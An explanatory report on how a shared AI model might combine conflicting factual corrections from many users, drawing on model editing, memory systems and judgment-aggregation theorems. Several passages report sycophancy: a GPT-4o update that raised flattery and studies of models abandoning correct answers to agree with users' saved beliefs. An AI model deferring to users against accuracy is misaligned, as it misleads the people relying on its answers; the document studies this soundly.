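# Combining conflicting factual corrections from many users into one shared AI model

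## Correcting a model that many people share

A large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT answers questions for many people, and some of its answers are wrong. People who notice an error often ask the provider, or the chatbot itself, to correct it. A correction request is a user's demand that the model treat a stated fact as true or false. These requests can conflict. Suppose one user writes that a bridge opened in 1897, another writes that it opened in 1903, and both use a shared model, meaning one model, or one store of facts behind it, that serves many users. The provider must then reject one of the corrections, stop using a shared model for these two users on this point, or have the answer mention both dates.

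Some correction requests have a legal basis. Under OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, a person who finds false information about themselves in ChatGPT's output can ask for it to be corrected or removed, which the company will consider "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". The technical condition matters because a provider may agree that a statement is false but lack a reliable way to fix it. According to OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a removal request must include links to the chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. The company judges accuracy from what the applicant sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts".

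Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), describes a complaint that the privacy group noyb made in March 2025. ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man, identified by his full name, had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. Ireland's data protection regulator now has the case. It may be legally difficult, but there are no conflicting corrections to combine, because one man wants a falsehood about himself removed and nobody is asking for the opposite. A fact about a bridge doesn't concern one particular person in this way, so anyone may submit a correction and nobody's word settles the matter.

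### Four places to keep a correction

A provider that accepts a correction can put it in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Model editing changes a trained model's answer about a fact without fully retraining the model. *CollabEdit* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Danielle Darrieux, spoke the language, French). The editing methods it builds on treat certain layers of the network as a lookup table, in which a key vector for the subject and relation retrieves a vector that leads to the answer. The editor then solves for a small change to the layer's weights that makes the same key lead to a new answer and leaves the other entries roughly as they were. *CollabEdit* extends this to several parties, who each edit a copy of the model before a server combines the changes. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara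 and Okada, 2026) has the same aim for institutions such as hospitals and financial firms, which cannot show one another their edits.

A correction can also end up in feedback data, the ratings and conversations that a provider uses in later training, but most of its content is lost there. A thumbs-down on an answer about a bridge shows that something displeased the user, but not whether it was the date, the span or the tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company withdrew the update within days. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. This is a problem for factual corrections because a model can please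 two users who believe opposite things by agreeing with each of them.

The third place for corrections is a shared store that the model reads before it answers. In Stanford Engineering's *How do we fix and update large language models?*, an interview from the early days of ChatGPT, Eric Mitchell compared editing a model's weights to changing a student's beliefs, and using a separate store to giving the student a notebook of corrections. His group built a system called SERAC that uses the notebook approach. Mitchell said that ten thousand notebook entries get mixed up less than ten thousand weight edits. Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a fresh copy of the model to imitate the old model with its notebook, then starting again with an empty notebook.

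Last, a system can store corrections separately for each user. For example, ChatGPT keeps Memories for an account, and the account holder can delete them. A correction stored this way changes only that user's answers, so the system doesn't have to reconcile contradictory requests from different people.

### A bridge and seven users

A small invented case shows what happens when they do meet. Take a fictional bridge and three statements about it:

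- p: the bridge opened before 1900;
- q: the bridge keeps its original span;
- r: the bridge has a heritage listing.

The bridge is listed (r) if and only if it opened before 1900 (p) and keeps its original span (q), or r ↔ (p ∧ q). Seven users send corrections.

| Users | p | q | r | As a string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | true | true | true | 111 |
| 2 | true | false | false | 100 |
| 2 | false | true | false | 010 |

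The strings give the three statements in the order p, q, r, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so 111 means that all three are true. The listing rule permits four of the eight possible strings (111, 100, 010 and 000). It excludes the rest, including 110, which describes an old bridge with its original span and no listing. Each of the seven users follows the rule, and at most three of them can be right about all three statements.

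A user's base is the set of statements that the user asks the model to accept. Two of the seven users have the base {p, not-q, not-r}. The profile is the collection of all the users' bases. The agenda is the list of statements that need a collective yes or no, here p, q and r. The listing rule is a constraint, which is a rule linking statements that every acceptable outcome must obey. An outcome is coherent if it is consistent with the constraint. A base need not cover the whole agenda. The base of a user who asks only for q, with no opinion about the opening date, fits two coherent outcomes, 111 and 010.

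Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, let the same base occur more than once in a profile. Otherwise, the seven users would be reduced to three opinions, with no record of how many people hold each. In model editing, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues treat repetition as a problem, which they call knowledge overlap, because many identical edits can hurt the model's performance on other edits.

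### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict is between two values for one fact, such as 1897 and 1903. Zheng and colleagues define a knowledge conflict as two edit requests that share a subject and a relation but name different objects. Such requests undermine each other within one round of editing. Across rounds, the later edit overwrites the earlier one, which the researchers regard as a natural resolution. But this resolves the conflict only by letting the last person to submit a correction decide the answer for everybody.

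Other statements conflict only when taken together. Suppose one user asks only for p, a second only for q and a third only for not-r. Any two of these requests are compatible, and no relation has two objects, so a search for pairs of rival values finds nothing. Yet the three together break the listing rule. Overwriting can produce this kind of conflict. If the latest request about p comes from a user who holds 100, and the latest about q and r from one who holds 010, the model ends at 110, which nobody requested. Zheng and colleagues mention composite conflicts but leave them to future work.

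Committees often face this problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each time after a majority vote. When it has to take a position in September on cutting the rest of the budget, its earlier votes have already limited its options. Corrections to a shared model also arrive piecemeal, but in much larger numbers. Mitchell spoke of hundreds to thousands of updates a day for a model with many users.

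Sometimes both users are right, but about different times. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, use the example of Beyoncé's latest album, which was *Renaissance* until *Cowboy Carter* came out. Logicians call a change of belief an update when the world has changed and a revision when the old belief was always wrong. The bridge may have had its original span in 2010 and lost it in a later repair. If so, attaching a date to q removes the conflict. A vote would be a poor way to settle it, since people who have not heard of the repair could easily outnumber those who have.

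Users may also disagree about the meaning of a word. Hase and colleagues cite the claim that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck", which is too vague to be plainly true or false until somebody defines the phrase. If engineers replaced the deck of the bridge and kept its arches, two users can agree on every fact about the stonework and still send opposite requests about whether the bridge keeps its "original span".

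These last two kinds are easy to mistake for plain contradictions. Hase and colleagues, who treat model editing as a form of belief revision, point out that requests in the usual research datasets are bare pairs of input and output, with no source or surrounding conversation, so we can't tell from them which year or which sense of a word the user had in mind. Somebody has to sort these cases out before any formal method can help, because two bases that contain q and not-q look contradictory whatever the reason. We assume that the seven users in the example mean the same thing by "original span" and are talking about the same day.

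### A theory from courts and databases

The formal theory of such conflicts predates language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces one branch, judgment aggregation, to legal scholarship by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, from 1986 on, about courts with several judges. In their best-known case, three judges must decide whether a contract forbade an action, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. Majority votes on each question can produce an incoherent verdict. The bridge example has the same logical form. In 2002, List and Pettit proved a general theorem about the problem, with promotions committees, trusts and public boards in mind.

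The other branch, belief merging, comes from computer science, where researchers needed to combine databases, sensor readings or expert opinions that contradicted one another. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed its standard form between 1998 and 2002.

This work only partly fits the problem of correcting a shared model. Belief merging generally assumes that sources are independent and equally reliable, whereas users may all have read the same mistaken website, and one person may run duplicate accounts to gain extra weight. List and Pettit consider only whether people accept or reject a proposition, not how confident they are, while a language model works with probabilities. Both branches also start from what people believe, whereas a correction request is a demand for a change that the sender may not believe is correct.

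Few researchers have tried to combine these fields. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) applies belief merging to machine-written summaries and describes its use in that area so far as limited. In model editing, Zheng and colleagues assume that all parties are trustworthy, which sets aside one of the theory's main concerns. A theorem about committees may well hold for a shared model too, but each case needs an argument that it does.

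### Four tests and five answers

An aggregation rule maps each profile to a collective set of accepted statements. The obvious requirement is coherence, which for the bridge means that the rule should never return 110.

The rule for combining corrections should also be strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their beliefs. This matters in practice for a public chatbot because a false request takes almost no effort to send.

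Truth-tracking is the tendency of a rule to return the true answer. If seven people submit conflicting dates for a bridge's opening, a rule can treat them all fairly and still return the wrong date. This is why trust in sources matters. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) revises English Wikipedia articles with material from other language editions. It withholds conflicting statements by default because it treats deciding which source to believe as an open problem.

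A provider that settles on 100 still has to make the model give that answer however the question is phrased, and apply it to any question that depends on it. Mitchell's example was an edit that makes Rishi Sunak prime minister of the United Kingdom. After the edit, the model should answer a question about the prime minister's children by talking about Sunak's children. MEND, an early editing method from Mitchell's group, did this badly.

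A provider can handle conflicting corrections in five ways. It can keep a separate set of corrections for each user, so that one user's requests don't affect another's answers. It can count the requests for and against each statement and follow the majority. It can use a merging operator, an aggregation rule that takes whole bases and a constraint and returns one coherent base as close as possible to what the users asked for. It can leave the decision to an arbiter, whether staff, a fixed program or a model, as the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia does with its readers' suggestions. Or it can have the model report that the point is disputed and who holds which view.

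## Give each user a separate set of corrections

If each user has a private set of corrections, the model can follow the corrections of all seven users in the bridge example. It gives three of them the answer 111, two the answer 100 and two the answer 010, and each of these answers is coherent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining many people's judgments into one collective set can meet certain reasonable conditions. Their theorem doesn't apply here, because nobody needs a collective set.

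Users also gain nothing by lying. Those who care only about their own answers get what they ask for, so they have no reason to misreport. Those who want to mislead others can't, because a false correction affects only the account that submitted it, no matter how many accounts a person creates.

Keeping each user's corrections separate also avoids an engineering problem that can arise when edits are merged. Sugawara and Okada studied edits designed to preserve a model's other knowledge. When a server merged several parties' edits using a weighting rule based on covariance statistics, the edits stopped working and the other knowledge deteriorated. Their remedy is exact only if each party makes all its edits in a single batch.

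None of this makes the answers true. At least four of the seven users hear something false.

### Storing corrections by account

The simplest method leaves the model's weights unchanged. The provider keeps a list of short statements for each account and adds it to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the prompt as p = [M_u ‖ q], where M_u is the list for user u, q is the question, and the bars mean that q follows M_u. Everyone uses the same model, but two users who ask the same question can get different answers because their lists differ.

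A long list takes up space and distracts the model, so many systems search it first and insert only the entries that resemble the question. This is Mitchell's notebook of corrections, with one notebook per user. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), however, the memory service Mem0 keeps all users' entries in the same physical storage and relies on a filter to return only those with the right user identifier. The search can also miss a relevant entry, such as one about the bridge's opening date when the question is about its heritage listing, even though the answer depends on the date.

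Other methods add components inside the network and leave its original weights unchanged. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) attaches a codebook of keys and values to one layer. When a question passes through the model, the editor compares the vector arriving at that layer with the stored keys. If the nearest key is close enough, the editor replaces the layer's output with that key's value to produce the corrected answer. Otherwise the layer runs as usual. *MELO* (2023) uses an index in a vector database to switch on small add-on modules called LoRA blocks. Each block adds a much smaller trained change, ΔW, to a frozen weight matrix, W₀. *WISE* (2024) copies a whole layer, writes the edits into the copy, and sends each input through either the original or the copy, depending on how strongly the input activates the copy. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) chooses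 among LoRA modules by the meaning of the input. Since the base weights stay frozen, a provider can undo an edit by removing its module.

These editors select an edit by what the question is about, regardless of who asks. In GRACE, each key has one value, so if two users ask about the bridge in the same words, a shared codebook can't return 1897 to one and 1903 to the other. The provider would need a separate codebook for each user or a lookup that includes the user's identity. This is an extrapolation from research in which one model receives a single stream of edits.

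*PersonaEdit* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) comes closer, because it uses model editing for personalization. It reports that large amounts of user data make editing require a lot of computation and cause edits to interfere with one another. It therefore groups similar items and edits in only a representative sample, and its results improve further when it also retrieves text into the prompt. Sampling suits corrections poorly, though it may work for someone's tastes, because a correction about a tunnel can't replace one about a bridge.

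### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can open a summary of what it remembers and type in a correction, or tell the chatbot that a remembered detail is wrong or out of date. To remove a detail, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up and any other source that contains it.

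The system also edits its own records. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that builds the memory from many conversations and updates it over time. For example, an entry about a trip planned for July is later changed to say that the user took the trip in July. This helps with outdated entries, but it means the memory isn't a fixed list of accepted correction requests.

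Anthropic's chatbot Claude saves memory as separate topics, which users can read, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that a correction to one topic will apply to every later conversation. But each project has its own memory, so one person can have several. Claude never saves some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

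Both companies present memory mainly as a record of the user's preferences, work and circumstances. They invite users to correct what the chatbot has remembered, but neither help page describes a way to change its answer to a factual question, such as one about a bridge. Users aren't completely separated either, because OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. One user's mistake could therefore contribute to a later model that everyone uses.

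### When an answer concerns other people

Suppose one employee tells a chatbot that the company dismissed a colleague, Anna, and another tells it that she resigned. If the chatbot stores each user's corrections separately, it later repeats each employee's own version to them, and Anna sees neither. This could easily happen, since Anthropic lists the people in a user's work and life among the things Claude remembers. Anthropic's ban on storing criminal history excludes one especially damaging kind of entry, but it doesn't cover claims about why someone left a job.

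Private corrections do even less for the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. He could correct the statement in his own account, but only he would see the correction, and he already knows the truth. Whatever legal claim he has, he needs a correction that changes other people's answers, because his neighbours would still get the false story.

Users may also take part in the same conversation. When OpenAI launched group chats in November 2025, the chats neither used personal memory nor created new memories, according to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). This protected privacy, but a user's private correction stopped working as soon as a friend joined. OpenAI stopped allowing new group chats on July 9, 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. People can still share an ordinary chat through a link, but the linked copy leaves out the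 panel that lists the memories behind an answer, so a reader may see 1903 with no sign that it came from someone's saved correction.

Alternatively, a group's members can share an assistant's memory. *MuPPET* (2026) tests assistants whose prompt contains both one user's private memory and a memory for the whole group. If the two memories conflict about the bridge, the assistant must again choose between people's claims.

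Current models handle conflicting information poorly even when the group has already chosen which version to use. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from about 80,000 messages in 50 real Chinese-language group chats that included an assistant. In one chat, a group planning a trip moves its departure from May 1 to April 30, and the assistant later has to write a reminder with the new date. With the full chat history available, the score on practical requests like this was 0.505 when the reply depended on a single memory and 0.303 when it involved conflicting ones. In all of these conflicts, the conversation had established which value was current. Users who keep insisting on different dates would presumably be harder to serve.

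### A private correction against the model's own knowledge

A private store doesn't remove the need to reconcile beliefs, because the model already has beliefs, in the loose sense that its weights favour certain answers. Suppose the weights favour 111 and a user saves only the correction not-p, that the bridge opened after 1900. The model still has the claims about the original span and the heritage listing from training. If it repeats both, the user gets 011, which breaks the listing rule. To be coherent, the model must also withdraw the claim about the listing, which the user never requested. If the correction was false, the user then has a second false belief, validly inferred from the first. Whether an edited model reliably draws such inferences is a separate technical question.

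Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, looked for this kind of damage in a simulation. Small language models played learners and questioned larger models about facts they had got wrong on their own. Accuracy was an average of 10.5% lower for learners taught by models with access to a user's history than for those taught by models without it. The learners were programs and each comparison used 100 questions, so the figure may not carry over to people.

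The other worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model switches from an answer it had previously got right to the one its user would favour. The test used generated conversations in which a user voices a plausible misconception, followed by a question to which that misconception suggests a wrong answer. On science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 1.1% of cases when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and in 2.6% to 3.7% when it saw only what one of three memory systems had saved. On moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7% to between 18.1% and 41.2%.

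The researchers mainly blame the step that turns a conversation into short notes, because it tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. In the moral cases, Mem0's rate hardly changed when the assistant had argued back, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had conceded the point.

The science figures are the relevant ones for corrections about bridges, and they are low. But those simulated users only mentioned a belief, while a correction request asks the model to adopt it. A private correction store that worked exactly as intended would repeat every false correction its owner had saved, which Bensal and colleagues count as an error.

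Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8% on questions where stored beliefs should have made no difference. Their program searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and one bad answer in three attempts counted as a failure, so the figure doesn't estimate everyday behaviour, but it does show that nearly all the models have the weakness. When the researchers filtered the memories to keep only those that closely resembled the question, deference to the user's beliefs fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

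### Who has the last word on a fact

Private corrections make the most sense when the user is the authority on the fact. If a woman says that she goes by Kate and prefers short answers, the chatbot has no better source, and another user who goes by Katherine doesn't contradict her. The opening date of a bridge, however, is the same for everyone. A private store can record that a user believes the bridge opened in 1903, but that record alone doesn't justify the chatbot in stating the date as fact.

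Sun and colleagues build this distinction into their test of 1,000 questions. Half are personal questions that need a user's history, and the other half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everybody. They also propose a way to enforce the distinction. The model's internal state is h(x) for question x alone and h(x,u) when it also has user u's history, so the history shifts the state by v_u = h(x,u) − h(x). A small classifier estimates whether this shift is distorting a factual answer. If the estimate passes a threshold, the strictest version of the method subtracts v_u, and the model answers as though it had no history. Across the variants they tried, the combined score on both kinds of question rose by more than 50% on average.

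However, applying this to every public fact would remove good corrections along with bad ones. Bensal and colleagues also tested users who were right, and found that a correct memory led the model to the right answer on 38% to 43% of the science questions it had initially got wrong. A provider that limits private stores to personal facts loses this benefit unless it has another way to accept good corrections for everybody.

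Many facts also fall between the two kinds. Users know what they want from an insurer, but not necessarily what the policy covers. The employee's story about Anna concerns the employee's own workplace, but the employee isn't the authority on why she left.

### One person's contradictory records

Even when a user's own corrections take priority, they can conflict with each other. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that one user's saved memories could contradict one another. Often one entry is out of date. *MemConflict* (Tao et al., 2026) tests whether memory systems can find the valid entry in such cases, and every question in its benchmark has one best answer.

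Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, study conflicts that the records can't settle. They wrote 541 cases for 40 invented people, of three types:

- In 193 cases a preference depends on the situation, and the question leaves the situation out. The best way to reach a firefighter about work, for example, depends on whether the firefighter is on deployment.
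- In 121 cases a habit keeps changing, such as a sleep schedule that never settles.
- In 227 cases sources disagree, as when a written insurance policy says one thing and somebody has promised an exception aloud.

Five models received the relevant memories and six distracting ones. Since there was no single correct answer, two other models graded the responses out of 20 on whether they noticed the conflict, explained it, showed suitable caution, asked for the missing information and stuck to the records. The best model averaged less than 15. Cases that depended on the situation were the easiest, averaging 14.79 from one of the graders, followed by conflicting sources at 11.92 and changing habits at 10.81. On changing habits, the models recounted the person's history accurately but still gave fixed advice. They scored above 3.5 out of 4 for sticking to the records but below 0.7 for asking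 useful questions.

The researchers also gave four memory systems simulated conversations containing the same conflicts. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and the other two in less than half. If a system saves the insurance policy but loses the spoken exception, the model cannot detect that anything needs clarifying.

Simple rules did poorly as well. Yang and colleagues tested three, each on one type of conflict: taking the latest entry, following the majority of entries, and trusting a fixed ranking of sources. The majority rule produced a tie in 28% of the cases where they used it. They designed the cases so that no single value was right and gave cautious answers higher grades, so rules that always pick a value were certain to score poorly. We can't tell from the study how often such conflicts arise in real accounts, but it shows that a provider can face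 the same choice between the latest entry, the majority and the most trusted source even with only one user.

With only one user, the chatbot can ask the firefighter whether the deployment is still on. Yang and colleagues therefore had models first choose among six actions, including committing to an answer, asking a question, checking a source and suggesting a trial the user could reverse. Claude Sonnet 5 then matched its advice to the evidence better and covered more of what mattered to the decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro also chose more suitable actions, but it left out more relevant detail, so its responses improved little overall.

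## Count the requests and follow the majority

The simplest way to combine conflicting corrections is to count the requests for and against each statement and have the model adopt the more popular answer. When thousands of people disagree about a fact, a provider that wants the shared model to give everyone the same answer has to choose one. It has nobody to ask which is right, whereas a chatbot that finds contradictions in one person's records can ask that person.

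Counting gives every account the same weight. It doesn't require anyone to judge who is right, which suits a company like OpenAI that says it can't investigate disputed facts. The provider can also explain the model's answer easily and in full, for example by saying that five users said the bridge opened before 1900 and two said it didn't. Each of the seven can check that the provider counted their request.

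There is also a mathematical argument for counting. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only way to choose between two options that meets a short list of conditions. In List and Pettit's summary, the method must return a result for every combination of votes, give all voters equal weight and treat the two options alike. *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) mentions a further condition, positive responsiveness, which means roughly that extra support never hurts an option and is enough to break a tie. Anyone who prefers another method for a single yes-or-no question must reject at least one of these conditions.

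Endriss also gives a version for several statements. If the number of participants is odd, majority voting on each statement is the only rule that

- treats all participants alike;
- treats all statements alike;
- decides each statement only by the votes on that statement;
- never drops a statement because it gained a supporter;
- always accepts either a statement or its negation, and never both.

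Coherence between different statements isn't on the list.

A tally of correction requests differs from a vote because users who are happy with the model's current answer have no reason to write in. Those who do may be a small and unusual minority. The theory sets this problem aside by assuming that every participant gives an opinion on every statement, as the seven users in the bridge example do.

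### Three majorities that contradict one another

The seven users' requests add up as follows.

| | p (opened before 1900) | q (original span) | r (heritage listing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reject | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Majority | true | true | false |

The majorities produce 110, which breaks the listing rule even though all seven users followed it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it is the same majority paradox that Kornhauser and Sager found in courts.

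This happens because the majorities consist of different people. Five users accept p and five accept q, but only the three who accept both have grounds for accepting r. With more conditions, there can be nobody who accepts them all. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They should do so if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different point, so each point wins by two votes to one, yet all three reject the sacrifice. Similarly, if heritage law set three conditions for listing a bridge, a shared model could learn from majority votes that a bridge meets all three, and from a unanimous vote that it isn't listed.

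### Why a different way of counting doesn't help

A provider might hope to avoid the paradox by requiring two thirds of the votes, or by using some cleverer formula. The theorem by List and Pettit shows that no formula of this general kind works. They ask for a rule with four properties:

- Universal domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile in which each user's own base is complete and coherent.
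- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the users exchange bases with one another.
- Systematicity: if the same users accept two statements, the result contains both or neither, and the votes determine the result in the same way for every statement and every profile.
- A rational result: the result contains each statement or its negation but not both, and it contains every statement on the agenda that follows logically from its contents.

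No rule has all four properties if the agenda includes two independent statements and their conjunction. In the bridge agenda, p and q are the independent statements, and r acts as their conjunction because the listing rule makes it equivalent to p ∧ q.

The proof begins with anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that only the number of supporters matters. Two statements with equally many supporters must therefore both pass or both fail. Suppose that three of the seven users now hold 111, one holds 100, one holds 010 and two hold 000. Then p, q and not-r each have four supporters. If all three statements pass, the result is 110, which is incoherent. If all three fail, the result must contain not-p, not-q and r, which is also incoherent because a listed bridge must have opened before 1900.

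The same argument works for any odd number of users of three or more. Place one user at each of 111, 100 and 010, and split the rest evenly between 111 and 000. Each added pair gives p, q and not-r one more supporter each, so their totals stay equal. For an even number of users, List and Pettit construct a profile in which r and not-r have the same number of supporters, so the rule must accept both or neither.

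The proof does not depend on where the threshold lies. It covers a two-thirds rule, a rule that always adopts the minority position, and even a rule that accepts a statement if an odd number of people support it.

The theorem is about committees, but it also applies to a shared model because the proof uses only the pattern of requests. List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable", and it is even harder to give up here because a provider can't choose who writes in. The theorem assumes complete bases, while most correction requests cover only one or two statements. The contradiction still arises, because a rule that handles incomplete bases must also handle complete ones, and those are enough to cause it.

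Giving up anonymity achieves little by itself. According to *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007), Pauly and van Hees replaced anonymity with the much weaker demand that the rule not be a dictatorship, and still found that no rule met all the conditions. Systematicity is therefore the more promising condition to relax. It combines independence, which means that only the votes on a statement affect the answer about it, with neutrality, which means that the same standard applies to every statement.

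### When majorities are safe

Counting doesn't always fail, and there is an exact test for when it can. A minimal contradiction is a set of statements that can't all be true, but that becomes coherent if any one is removed. For the bridge, the minimal contradiction {p, q, not-r} has three members, and the others, such as {r, not-p}, have two.

In *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe (2010) restate their earlier result that majority voting on each statement is coherent for every profile if and only if the number of participants is odd and every minimal contradiction in the agenda has exactly two members.

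Two statements that each have majority support can't contradict each other, because at least one user accepts both and each user's base is coherent. This argument fails for three statements that contradict each other only when taken together. Endriss divides the participants into three groups, each of which rejects a different one of the three. Every participant is coherent, but about two thirds of them support each statement, so all three pass.

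Unrelated facts therefore pose no problem. If the agenda covers whether one bridge opened before 1900 and whether a tunnel in another country has two lanes, each statement can contradict only its own negation. Simple implications are also safe. A bridge that opened before 1900 also opened before 1950, so it would be contradictory to accept the first statement and reject the second, but majorities can't produce that combination.

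Safe agendas are hard to recognize. Endriss reports that testing an agenda for this property is among the hardest problems in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP, the class that contains many well-known scheduling and routing problems. This result describes the worst case, and a small agenda like the bridge's is easy to check by hand. But a shared model has a very large agenda, which grows with every new kind of correction. A new correction can also link facts that were previously unrelated, as a question about a bridge's heritage listing links its opening date and its span.

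An unsafe agenda produces incoherent majorities only for some profiles. In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List (2007) look for patterns of opinion under which majorities stay coherent. Endriss explains that they do if every minimal contradiction contains two statements that no participant accepts together. The bridge profile fails this test because the users at 111 accept p and q, those at 100 accept p and not-r, and those at 010 accept q and not-r. If the two users at 010 had instead sent 000, nobody would have accepted both q and not-r, and the majority outcome would have been 100, which is coherent.

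List and Pettit suggest that a group might reach a favourable pattern by discussing the question until its members' views converge, though they note doubts that discussion has this effect. This seems unlikely to work for a chatbot's users, who don't meet and may not know that anyone disagrees with them.

### Three dates and one dictator

Majority voting can also fail in the simplest kind of conflict, where users give different values for a single fact. Suppose the bridge opened in 1897, 1903 or 1910, and three users ask for 1897, two for 1903 and two for 1910. If the provider takes a separate yes-or-no vote on each date, 1897 loses four to three and the other two dates each lose five to two, so the majority rejects every possible date.

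The minimal contradiction here is {not 1897, not 1903, not 1910}. With only two candidate dates, every contradiction would be a pair, and a majority vote among an odd number of users would always produce an answer. Majority voting also avoids contradiction if the true date might be missing from the list, because rejecting all three dates is then coherent, but the model still has no date to give.

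An obvious reply is to choose the most popular date, 1897. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) calls this kind of support a plurality, as opposed to a majority. Choosing by plurality gives a coherent answer unless there is a tie, but it violates independence. If the two users who favour 1910 switch to 1903, then 1903 beats 1897 by four to three, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether 1897 is right.

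Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, show how much independence costs. Their main theorem drops anonymity, and it no longer requires the rule to treat all statements alike. It keeps universal domain and a complete, coherent result, and adds two conditions:

- Independence: the answer on each statement depends only on who accepts that statement.
- Unanimity: if everyone accepts a statement, so does the rule.

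If the statements on the agenda are connected closely enough, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships. Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings of options follows as a special case, at least for rankings without ties.

"Closely enough" means that the statements meet two conditions. A chain of conditional entailments must lead from every statement to every other, and some minimal contradiction must become coherent when an even number of its members are negated. One statement conditionally entails another if, given some further statements compatible with either side of the question, accepting the first forces you to accept the second. The three dates qualify. Accepting 1897 rules out 1903, and once 1910 is excluded, ruling out 1903 leads back to 1897. Nehring and Puppe reach the same result for elections with a fixed number of seats, where one seat with at least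 three candidates has the same logical form as one date with three rival values. Their version also assumes that extra support never hurts a statement.

For the three dates, the theorem can be proved in a few steps. A group of users "wins" on a statement if the rule accepts the statement whenever exactly those users support it.

1. Power spreads from one statement to the others. Suppose that group C wins on "1897". Let its members say 1897 and everyone else say 1910. The answer is 1897, so the rule accepts "not 1910", which only C supports. C therefore wins on "not 1910" as well. Now let C say 1903 while the others still say 1910. The rule rejects 1910 because C wins, and 1897 because everyone rejects it, which leaves 1903. So C wins on "1903" too, and similar steps cover the remaining statements.
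2. Adding members to a winning group gives another winning group. Let C say 1897, the new members 1903 and the rest 1910. The answer is 1897, so the rule accepts "not 1910", and the supporters of that statement are exactly the enlarged group.
3. If two groups C and D both win, so do the users who belong to both. Let those users say 1910, let the other members of C say 1903, and let everyone outside C say 1897. All of C rejects 1897 and all of D rejects 1903, so the answer must be 1910. Its only supporters are the users who belong to both groups.
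4. It follows that the users who belong to every winning group also form a winning group. This group can't be empty, because unanimity stops a date that everyone rejects from passing. Take any user in it. No statement can pass without that user's support, so the answer is always the date that this user names.

The theorem shows only that if a rule decides each date separately and never overrides a unanimous vote, then it always adopts the same account's answer. The person behind that account, called the dictator in the proof, may know nothing about bridges and may be unaware of having this power.

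### The bridge agenda and the power of one objection

The bridge agenda doesn't quite meet this theorem's conditions. Rejecting p leads to rejecting r, and for a bridge that opened before 1900, rejecting r leads to rejecting q. But no rejection leads to accepting p, q or r, so the chains don't connect every statement to every other.

This leaves room for a rule that isn't a dictatorship, but the rule is hardly attractive. Nehring and Puppe consider an agenda with exactly the four permitted strings of the bridge example. They find that only one rule treats participants alike, satisfies independence and unanimity, and never rejects a statement because it gained support. Under this rule, the model accepts any of p, q and r only if every user accepts it.

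The model would describe the bridge as newer, altered and unlisted (000), which none of the seven users requested. The rule would reject p although five of the seven accept it. Worse, anyone with an account could make the model deny that a bridge is old, however many others disagreed.

### Asking a different question about the date

For dates, a better solution is to change the agenda, the set of yes-or-no statements people vote on. Nehring and Puppe stress that whether coherent voting is possible depends on which statements describe the outcomes. They give the median, the middle value when people's answers are put in order, as a classic example of a rule that works.

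The provider can count how many users think the bridge opened before 1903 and how many think it opened before 1910, instead of holding a vote on each date. Three of the seven users say it opened before 1903, and five say it opened before 1910. By majority, then, the bridge opened no earlier than 1903 but before 1910. The only candidate in that range is 1903, which is also the median of the seven requested dates. Every minimal contradiction is now a pair, such as "before 1903" and "not before 1910", so the result is always coherent when the number of users is odd.

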